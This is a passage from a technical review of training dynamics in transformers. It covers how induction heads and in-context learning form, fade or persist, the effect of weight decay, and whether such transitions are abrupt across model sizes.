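In-context learning also declined more slowly when the data had more classes. A moderately Zipfian mix of classes delayed the peak, and a very uneven mix prevented in-context learning from forming. Singh and colleagues suggest that natural language's large vocabulary and Zipfian word frequencies may be why nobody had reported the same decline in large language models. They did not train any language models, but the decline also occurred when they replaced the images with token embeddings from LLaMA models.

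### A hybrid strategy with shared parts

Memorization is only part of what replaces in-context learning. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) reproduced the decline of in-context learning in a two-layer attention-only transformer small enough to analyze in detail. The context contained two labeled characters, and the task had 12,800 classes. They used Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001 and list no weight decay.

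The model's final strategy combined memorization with use of the context. The model had memorized which label belongs to which character, but it could use these pairings only if the correct label appeared somewhere in the context, even next to the wrong character. When the correct label was present, the model chose it over the other label 98.7% of the time. When it was absent, accuracy over all 12,800 labels was 0.08%.

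Swapping the two labels in the context showed which strategy the model was using, because copying and the hybrid strategy then give different answers. Copying dominated at first, the two strategies coexisted between about 3 million and 20 million sequences, and the hybrid dominated after that.

Both strategies use the same second-layer heads, which attend to a label and copy it to the output. The change is in the first layer, where heads attend from each label to the character before it for copying, as previous-token heads do, and from each label to itself for the hybrid. When Singh and colleagues put the final second layer into earlier snapshots of the model, the snapshots behaved almost as before, except those from the very start of training. When they kept the first layer from one snapshot and let the rest of the network advance to later stages of training, the model still behaved as it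 had at that snapshot.

The shared heads also help in-context learning to form. On data that only copying could solve, a new network stayed on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when Singh and colleagues gave it a finished second layer from a model that had ended up with the hybrid. That layer might have kept traces of earlier copying, so they repeated the test with networks trained only on data that required the hybrid. Second layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training still made copying learnable, while earlier and later ones did not. Having a rival strategy available therefore sped up copying, whereas in the experiments of Edelman and colleagues a simpler strategy delayed the better one.

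If the two strategies only competed, removing the rival should make copying easier to learn, but here it made copying harder. Circuit efficiency is also harder to calculate when circuits share weights. If two strategies use the same second layer, the weight decay penalty on that layer does little to favour either one, so weight decay can affect which one prevails only through the parts they don't share.

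Singh and colleagues reproduce the rise and fall with a small model of four vectors. The vectors b and c stand for the shared parts, a for the first layer's role in copying and d for its role in the hybrid. Capital letters are the values a finished circuit would have:

loss = (‖ABC − abc‖² + μ) · ‖DBC − dbc‖² + α‖ad‖²

Here abc means all products of one entry from each vector. The last term penalizes having both a and d, since the first layer cannot fully support both strategies. The vector d is longer than the others, so it takes longer to learn.

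Once copying is complete and d is still zero, the loss is μ‖DBC‖². If μ is positive, some error remains, so gradient descent then builds d and removes a. If μ is zero, the loss is already at its minimum, so copying stays. The formula has no weight-decay term, so a small remaining difference in loss is enough to cause the switch without weight decay.

This suggested that changing the data could preserve in-context learning. In the original task, the context usually contained a different drawing of the character to be classified, so the match was imperfect. When Singh and colleagues made the two drawings identical, in-context learning persisted in the small model and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer model like the one from 2023. Weight decay is therefore not the only factor that can determine which strategy survives.

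### Replacement by a more accurate circuit

A circuit can also lose its role because a better one develops. In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on a problem that copying cannot solve. Each of three tasks paired 64 classes of item with labels in a different way. The model saw four item–label pairs from one task and had to infer which task it was in to label a new item. Training used plain SGD with a learning rate of 0.01, and the paper lists no weight decay.

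The model went through three phases, each with its own circuit:

| Phase | What the circuit uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The new item only | 30–40% |
| 2 | The new item and the labels in the context | About 75% |
| 3 | The new item and complete item–label pairs | 100% |

The middle circuit works by elimination. Suppose there are only two tasks, K classes with K different labels, and no item with the same label in both tasks. The new item then has two possible labels. If one of them already belongs to another item in the context, the other must be correct. With four pairs in the context, this happens with probability 4/(K − 1), and otherwise the model has to guess. Its accuracy is therefore

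½ + 2/(K − 1)

or about 79% for K = 8 and 56% for K = 32. Models that could use only this circuit's attention patterns matched the predictions almost exactly.

This sequence doesn't require a preference for small weights, because each new circuit lowers the loss. The last circuit also doesn't require the earlier ones. When Minegishi and colleagues supplied the last circuit's attention patterns from the start, the model went straight to 100% accuracy. Models also skipped the middle phase when there were many classes, where elimination rarely helps.

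Replacement also depended on the model's capacity. With two attention heads instead of one, the first circuit stayed in one head while the last developed in the other. Similarly, in the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, heads that had memorized common phrases were still present after induction heads formed. Circuits may be less likely to replace one another in a large model with many heads.

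In Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, a general solution gives way to a specialized one with weight decay explicitly set to zero. Their two-layer transformer had to infer eight hidden coefficients from examples, as in the regression task described earlier, but the coefficients came from a fixed set of M possibilities. A model could treat the coefficients as unknown numbers and estimate them by ridge regression:

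(XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

where X contains the inputs, y the outputs and σ² = 0.125 is the variance of the noise. This works for any coefficients. Or the model could memorize the M possibilities and average them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples well. A possibility whose total squared error is larger by 1 gets only e⁻⁴, or about 2%, of the weight. Memorizing predicts better on the training tasks but fails on new ones.

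With few possibilities, the models went directly to the memorizing solution. With 16 to 128, they first moved towards ridge regression and then away from it. Loss on new tasks was lowest at about step 2,600 with 16 possibilities and step 14,700 with 128, out of 150,000 steps. The learning rate was still rising steadily at both points, so a change in the schedule doesn't explain the reversal. With 362 or more possibilities, the models settled on ridge regression.

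(The σ² in the formula restrains the coefficients that the model estimates from its context. It puts no penalty on the transformer's own weights.)

Carroll and colleagues explain the reversal by the trade-off in the free-energy formula, which favours a simple solution at first and a more accurate one later. Consistent with this, the estimated local learning coefficient of the memorizing models rose with M and passed that of ridge regression at about the point where the reversals began. It then levelled off above M = 32, which they had not expected. The formula also implies that ridge regression should always be replaced eventually. This did not happen for large M, and they could not determine why, but they suggest limited capacity or too little training as possible reasons.

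### Weight decay in language-model pretraining

The pretraining studies that varied λ measured loss, weights and later performance, but not which circuits the models used.

D'Angelo and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters for 50,000 steps with weight decay λ set to 0, 0.1 and 0.3. The runs with weight decay had a higher loss for much of training but finished with a lower one. Even without weight decay, the models performed about equally well on training text and new text, so there was little overfitting to prevent. A run without weight decay reproduced the entire loss curve of a run with it when the learning rate was adjusted to match the ratio of learning rate to weight norm (η/‖w‖), but only in full 32-bit precision.

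This is strong evidence that weight decay changes the loss mainly through the size of the steps, but weaker evidence about circuits. D'Angelo and colleagues set out to explain a reduction in loss that was only about 0.02 in earlier work, and a loss averaged over all tokens could easily hide a change in how a model handles a small share of them.

Han and colleagues show that loss does not capture all the effects of weight decay. They pretrained Llama-2 and OLMo-2 models with different values of λ, then fine-tuned each one on tasks such as reasoning problems. The table compares the best values of λ before and after fine-tuning on those problems.

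| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the longest-trained group, pretraining loss was 2.609 at λ = 0.1, 2.621 at λ = 0.3 and 2.706 at λ = 1.0, but the two models with the higher losses did noticeably better after fine-tuning.

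With stronger decay, simple linear classifiers could also usually identify a text's sentiment or topic more accurately from a model's internal vectors. The gap between loss on new text and loss on training text shrank steadily as λ rose, which conflicts somewhat with the claim that decay has no regularizing effect in pretraining. However, Han and colleagues tested much larger values of λ than D'Angelo and colleagues did.

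The result most closely related to induction heads concerns the rank of the attention matrices, which is the number of independent directions each matrix uses. The product of a head's key and query weights determines where the head attends, and the product of its value and output weights determines what it copies. In the OLMo-2 models, a weight decay of λ = 1.0 cut the rank of the key-query matrix roughly in half but left the value-output matrix close to full rank. At the usual λ = 0.1, both were nearly full rank.

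Weight decay lowers the rank of the product because it acts on the two factors instead of on the product itself. The penalty on a direction of strength s in the product is smallest when each factor contributes √s, which gives (λ/2)(s + s) = λs. The total penalty is then proportional to the sum of the strengths, which tends to remove weak directions altogether. A squared penalty on the product would be λs²/2 for each direction, which is negligible for small s and would leave many weak directions in place. The derivation assumes a penalty in the loss, so it applies only approximately to AdamW.

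An induction head has to match many different tokens, so very strong decay might weaken its matching before its copying. There is little sign of this at λ = 0.1. Han and colleagues did not measure induction heads. They also did not run the control with matched η/‖w‖, so step size could have caused some of these changes too.

### Separating formation from survival

A penalty can be too weak to affect whether a circuit forms and still strong enough to determine whether it lasts. In an invented example, an in-context circuit first lowers the loss by 0.1 and adds 50 to the squared weight norm. An L2 penalty of strength 0.0001, with the usual factor of one half, then rises by 0.0025, which is far too little to prevent the circuit from forming. Later, a memorizing circuit could replace it and lower the loss by another 0.001, but would add a further 50 to the squared norm. The penalty would again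 rise by 0.0025, which is more than the reduction in loss, so the in-context circuit stays. A new circuit often lowers the loss a lot when nothing else does its job, but only a little when another circuit already does.

Weight decay also has more influence later in training because its effect accumulates. In the fastest language-model run, it could remove only a few percent of a weight before induction heads emerged. With ηλ constant at 0.00005, 100,000 steps of decay would remove more than 99% of each weight in a circuit that the gradient no longer maintained.

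In a language model, the two effects could be separated by turning decay on or off at the emergence point. Xu did something similar in small networks by removing decay after grokking. If decay helps a circuit, four runs would give different results depending on when it acts:

| Decay before emergence | Decay after emergence | If decay affects only formation | If decay affects only survival |
|---|---|---|---|
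| On | On | Usual timing, circuit stays | Usual timing, circuit stays |
| On | Off | Usual timing, circuit stays | Usual timing, circuit fades |
| Off | On | Changed timing or no circuit | Usual timing, circuit stays |
| Off | Off | Changed timing or no circuit | Usual timing, circuit fades |

The two runs with decay before emergence could share one checkpoint, and the two without it could share another. This would remove differences in starting weights and early data within each pair. The learning rate would also need adjusting to keep its ratio to the weight norm, η/‖w‖, the same.

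Prefix matching alone would be a poor measure of survival. In Singh and colleagues' two-layer model, the second-layer heads still helped copy labels after the model had stopped using the context to decide which label was right. Other heads can also replace individual induction heads, as happens in billion-parameter models, so the measurement should cover all heads together.

A better test would make the context conflict with what the model has memorized, as the swapped labels did. A passage could mention a man called Harry Smith several times and end with "Harry". The model would predict "Smith" if it copies from the context and "Potter" if it relies on a memorized phrase. A second version could also mention a Beth Potter, to detect a hybrid mechanism that uses memorized pairs only when the second word is already in the context. Measuring how often the model predicts "Smith" in such passages,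 from the emergence point to the end of training, would show whether copying survives. Removing the induction heads at each checkpoint would show whether they are still responsible for it.

Existing language-model runs show no decline like the one in the character experiments. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the in-context learning score stayed near 0.4 nats after the transition, and in Hoogland and colleagues' models, the induction heads were still present at step 50,000. Both teams used weight decay, which might have helped preserve the heads. But natural text keeps introducing new names and phrases, so copying still lowers the loss however much the model memorizes. That may be enough to preserve copying without weight decay (λ = 0).

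## How abrupt the changes are, and whether other mechanisms and larger models show them

A curve can jump even if the model changes gradually, because of how researchers score the model, how they measure time or how far apart they save checkpoints. An average can also hide sudden changes. The evidence that induction heads form abruptly holds up against most of these objections, but how quickly they form is harder to establish in larger models.

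### Scores that turn steady progress into a jump

Earlier work had reported that large language models suddenly show abilities that smaller ones lack. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that these apparent jumps come from measuring performance with nonlinear or discontinuous scores. Suppose a ten-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right. If the model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, its score is p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, the score rises from 0.1% to 3%, 35% and 90%.

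On addition problems, improvement was gradual when measured by correct digits instead of correct answers. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists did not think this fully refuted the idea of emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps but not all.

This dispute is about model size, whereas induction heads form over time within a single training run. Improvement on a task can look sudden when plotted against one and gradual when plotted against the other. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) describes tasks on which performance jumps with model size, although each model learns them gradually during training.

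The main measures of induction have no threshold. The prefix-matching score is an average of attention, and the in-context learning score is a difference between two average losses. Aoyama and colleagues also tracked how directly a head's output raises the score of the correct token, and that token's rank among the model's 50,257 options. Both changed abruptly at about the same time as prefix matching. Accuracy, the one measure with a threshold, rose slightly later. If thresholding had created the jump, it should have appeared only in accuracy.

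Attention within a head is a nonlinear function of the scores. With 100 tokens to choose from, attention to the right one goes from 10% to 90% as its score advantage grows from 2.4 to 6.8, so attention follows an S-shaped curve even when the score grows steadily. This nonlinearity is part of the model rather than an artifact of the measurement, because the head really does copy much more from the right token at the end of the rise than at the start.

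### The time axis and gaps between checkpoints

How abrupt a change looks also depends on the length of the run. Olsson and colleagues saw the transition between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is a quarter of a 10-billion-token run, like those of their small models, but less than 1% of a 300-billion-token run. It may be fairer to compare the change with the training before it. In their models the two took about equally long, as they did in the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, at about 8,500 steps each. These changes are fast compared with a full pretraining run, but they take many steps.

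Some training steps also move the weights further than others, so a change could look sudden because the steps got longer. The learning-rate schedule cannot have lengthened the steps in Hoogland and colleagues' model, which was trained at a constant learning rate.

Sparse checkpoints are a more serious problem. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) followed attention heads through the training of three public models. One of its measures, selectivity, is a head's attention to the token that induction should copy, divided by its average attention to other positions. In Pythia 1B, the strongest induction head of the final model had a selectivity of 3.9 at 1.1 billion tokens and 172 at the next checkpoint, at 6.3 billion. Xu therefore dates induction in this model to about 6 billion tokens. But a separate calibration in the paper includes a checkpoint at 2.1 billion tokens, where the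 most selective head was already at 125. At least one strong induction head had therefore formed within a third of the tokens that the main series needed to show one.

### Progress that the loss does not show

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task in which each input has n bits and its label depends on whether an odd number of k particular bits are ones. The network has to discover which bits matter, and knowing only some of them gives no better than chance accuracy. Performance stayed flat and then jumped. Their analysis showed that gradient descent gradually strengthened the correct solution throughout, without any visible effect on loss or error. This rules out the possibility that training found the right bits by random search.

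So a sudden improvement need not mean a sudden change in the weights. Induction circuits seem to have a similar preparatory period, since attention can improve while the loss is flat. Xu found another early sign in the participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions a head's output uses. In the Pythia head above, it rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, when selectivity was still only 0.2. In all ten induction heads Xu sampled across the three models, the ratio was high by the time the head became selective. Many other heads also had high ratios, so the measure alone could not identify the future induction heads.

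Even granting this objection, attention and behaviour change quickly, though the preparation underlying that change is slower. An explanation of the transition has to cover both.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, make nearly the opposite point. If a model learns many skills suddenly but at different times, the average loss can still fall smoothly. To find such skills, they split each example's change in loss into contributions from different directions in weight space. For an example x and a direction b, the contribution of one training interval is approximately

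(slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b)

plus a correction for curvature. They then grouped examples whose loss changed in similar ways along the same direction.

In a transformer with 9 million parameters that added three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions but not the skill of carrying a one. In the best group, only 51% of the examples involved a carry. Grouping examples by their loss along separate directions raised this to 97%. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, this second method found groups such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. The loss for these groups changed suddenly along particular directions while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth.

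The count of hidden breakthroughs in the addition model is less persuasive. About 36% of groups qualified with the new method, compared with none for the ordinary loss curves. A group qualifies if its point of greatest acceleration comes, on average, after the overall loss has flattened. Even a gentle curve has a point of greatest acceleration, so the criterion tests when a change happened, not how sharp it was.

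If breakthroughs hidden by the average loss are common, induction heads are unusual mainly because they help predict so many tokens that the average loss shows a bump. The hypothesis that weight decay lets induction replace n-gram lookup would then explain only one of many sudden changes.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) studied how heads that follow grammatical links develop in BERT, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it. In the phrase "builds ugly nests", grammar links "nests" to both "builds" and "ugly". One head might follow links between verbs and their objects, and another links between adjectives and their nouns. For each type of link, they took the best head and checked whether the word it attended to most matched a standard grammatical analysis.

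The loss dropped steeply in all three runs between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Syntactic attention jumped at the start of the drop and then levelled off. Grammatical ability improved suddenly a little later, as measured by whether the model scored sentences like "These patients do respect themselves" higher than ones like "These patients do respect himself".

They also checked whether the jumps came from the choice of measure. They replaced the count of correct links with the amount of attention on the correct word, and grammar accuracy with the relative probability of the correct sentence. Both jumps remained, as they did when the time axis was the size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting point, or the approximate length of the path the weights had taken. No one has reported as thorough a check of the time axis for induction heads.

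Does syntactic attention cause the improvement in grammar? Among 25 BERT models that differed in their random seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. So Chen and colleagues intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

loss = ordinary loss + c · (attention between grammatically linked words)

A positive c discourages syntactic attention and a negative c encourages it. The table gives averages over three runs.

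| Intervention | Loss at 100,000 steps | Grammar accuracy at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar accuracy at 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Discouraged throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Discouraged for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |

When they discouraged syntactic attention throughout training, neither the jump in attention nor the later jump in grammar clearly occurred. The loss began to fall rapidly at about step 6,000, earlier than usual, as the model learned to use more distant words. This suggests that syntactic attention competes with the strategy of using distant words. Suppressing syntactic attention briefly made it appear sooner and more strongly, but after a long suppression it never showed its usual jump. The models did worst when the suppression ended partway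 through the other strategy's transition.

This is strong evidence that the attention pattern, or something closely tied to it, drives the grammatical improvement. But grammatically linked words are often close together, and the suppressed models also paid less attention to nearby words in general, so the penalty may have removed useful local information along with syntax.

Chen and colleagues used AdamW and largely followed an earlier replication of BERT, but they do not report a value for weight decay. With their learning rate and warm-up, decay alone would have shrunk a weight by about 14% by step 20,000 at λ = 0.1, or 1.5% at λ = 0.01. The norm of the classifier weights grew throughout training, and it grew faster when grammar improved, whereas in modular addition the weight norm falls during the clean-up phase. Still, only runs with different λ could rule out a contribution from weight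 decay.

### The plateau before factual recall

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, varied weight decay. They trained transformers on invented biographies of 64,000 people, each with a birthplace, an employer and four other attributes. Each biography combined sentence templates in a new way, and they tested the models on each person with templates they had not used for that person in training. To do well, a model had to learn the facts rather than memorize sentences.

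Learning had three phases. The models quickly learned how common each attribute value was, so they could guess a plausible birthplace for anyone. Their loss then plateaued at the lowest level possible without knowing anything about individuals. After the plateau, they gradually learned facts about particular people, so the sudden change was the end of the plateau.

During the plateau, the models learned to attend to the person's name when predicting an attribute. Before they learned this, the learning signal from an error in a predicted birthplace went mostly to irrelevant words. To test this explanation, Zucchet and colleagues restarted training from the same initial weights but supplied attention patterns from a snapshot of an earlier run. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 worked worse than those of an untrained model,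 probably because attention then goes to words that identify the type of attribute instead of the name. As with the symbol-counting models of Edelman and colleagues, an easy early strategy directed attention to the wrong place.

The data also affected the timing. The plateau lengthened almost in proportion to the number of people, and it shortened when some people appeared much more often than others. Starting with a small group and then adding the rest also helped. With 128,000 people, a model trained this way recalled 95% of attributes. Training on a fixed group of 83,000 would have given about 63% across the whole population, because the model would have learned nothing about the others.

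Their default weight decay was λ = 0.1. At the default peak learning rate of 0.0004, the decay timescale was 25,000 steps, longer than the whole 16,000-step run. They also tried λ = 0.01, 0.03, 0.3 and 1, and found the same three phases. If decay had to shrink a competitor first, a plateau that fitted into 16,000 steps at λ = 0.01 would end within 160 steps at λ = 1, which is hard to reconcile with the similar curves they report. However, they tuned the learning rate η separately for each λ, so ηλ, which sets the decay rate, may have varied less than λ did. They also did not test λ = 0. Even so, of these studies, this one comes closest to testing how λ affects an early transition in a model trained on realistic sentences.

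The phases also appeared when a recurrent layer, which carries information forward in a running memory, replaced attention. A slow-forming attention circuit can explain the plateau in transformers, but other architectures evidently have to solve a similar problem.

### Attention sinks and the turnover of induction heads

Besides Pythia 1B, Xu studied OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses only about 1 billion for each token. In all three models, many heads eventually become attention sinks, which put much of their attention on the first token whatever the text. Xu counted a head as a sink if its attention to the first token was at least 30 times the baseline and this was its strongest pattern. For induction, the threshold was 50 times the baseline. The table shows the first checkpoint at which each model reached a milestone.

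| Milestone | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three induction heads | 6 billion tokens | 23 billion | 20 billion (first checkpoint) |
| 10% of heads are sinks | 6 billion | 264 billion | 41 billion |
| 50% of heads are sinks | 300 billion | 264 billion | 419 billion |
| Final share of sinks | 58% | 81% | 76% |

The two OLMo models took 11 to 21 times as many tokens to turn half of all heads into sinks as to form three induction heads. Xu concludes that these are two separate transitions. That seems right for OLMo 1B, but the size of the gap depends on what share of sinks is used as the milestone. In OLMoE, the share passed 10% after only twice as many tokens as the induction heads took to form.

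The share of sinks in OLMo 1B jumped from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints, whereas in Pythia and OLMoE it rose gradually. But those two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, almost 60 times the width of the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form, so even a fairly gradual change could fit between them. Xu attributes the difference between OLMo and OLMoE to architecture, but with one run of each model, chance could also have contributed.

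Xu's date of 23 billion tokens for induction in OLMo can also be reconciled with the judgement of Aoyama and colleagues that the transition was probably over by OLMo's first checkpoint, which is at 2 billion tokens in the version Xu used, because the two dates refer to different events. The emergence point marks the start of the best head's rise, whereas Xu's date is the first checkpoint at which three heads exceed a strict threshold. The final OLMo circuit has only three heads by this measure. One of them already passed the threshold at 2 billion tokens and a second by 10 billion, so induction could well have begun before the first checkpoint even though three heads didn't pass until 23 billion.

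The heads that perform induction also change during training. Xu compared the heads that passed the threshold when induction was first detectable with those that passed at the end. Only about a third of all these heads were in both groups. In OLMo, the one early head still passed at the end, and two more had joined it. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads lost the pattern almost completely, with selectivity falling from 165 to 3 and from 156 to 1. By contrast, no head that became a sink ever stopped being one.

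Some heads that lost the induction pattern became sinks, and removing these at the end of training had no clear effect on induction. But one of OLMoE's strongest early heads instead came to attend to the previous copy of the current token, which is also a useful step in induction. Removing this head lowered accuracy on a synthetic induction test by 3.1 percentage points, a large loss given that the full model scored only 4–5%. So tracking individual heads by their attention pattern could make a change of role look like the disappearance of the circuit. Xu did not compare weight decay values, so these results cannot show whether weight decay contributes to the turnover.

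### Shared phases across architectures and sizes

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines models' predictions instead of their attention heads. It compares 1,418 checkpoints with simple n-gram statistics, which predict a word from up to four words before it. The models included Pythia (14 million to 12 billion parameters), two sizes of GPT-2, and small versions of Mamba and RWKV, neither of which uses standard attention.

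All the models went through the same three phases. At first, word frequency increasingly influenced their predictions. Its influence then fell while that of five-word sequences rose sharply, and finally both changed more slowly. These statistics and a measure of how similar a word's meaning is to its context together explained up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of three architectures trained on identical data had correlations of at least 0.93.

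Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the task of predicting the next word may be the main cause of these phases. Their results support this for the early n-gram phases, since models without attention heads also went through them. The results are weaker evidence about induction, because the test items were words in single sentences with no capitalized word after the first, which excludes most names and leaves little for an induction head to copy. The n-gram phases also differ from induction heads in timing. Models that processed about 0.5 million tokens per step generally reached the n-gram phases in fewer steps than Pythia, which processed 2 million, whereas the formula for induction heads predicts that smaller batches and shorter contexts require more steps.

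The evidence for larger models therefore depends on which change one has in mind.

| Change | Largest model checked | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Joint rise of prefix matching and in-context learning (Olsson and colleagues) | 13 billion parameters | Few snapshots near the change |
| N-gram phases (Michaelov and colleagues) | 12 billion | Measures predictions, not circuits |
| Start of the induction heads' rise (Aoyama and colleagues) | 7 billion | One batch size and context size above 350 million |
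| Attention sinks and head turnover (Xu) | 7 billion, about 1 billion active | One run per model |
| Factual-recall plateau (Zucchet and colleagues) | 400 million | Invented biographies |
| Syntactic attention (Chen and colleagues) | BERT-Base, 12 layers | Fills in hidden words, does not predict the next one |
| Breakthroughs hidden in the average loss (Kangaslahti and colleagues) | 40 million | Depends on the chosen directions in weight space |

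The experiments that intervene on a circuit during training, and so say most about causes, all used models of well under a billion parameters.
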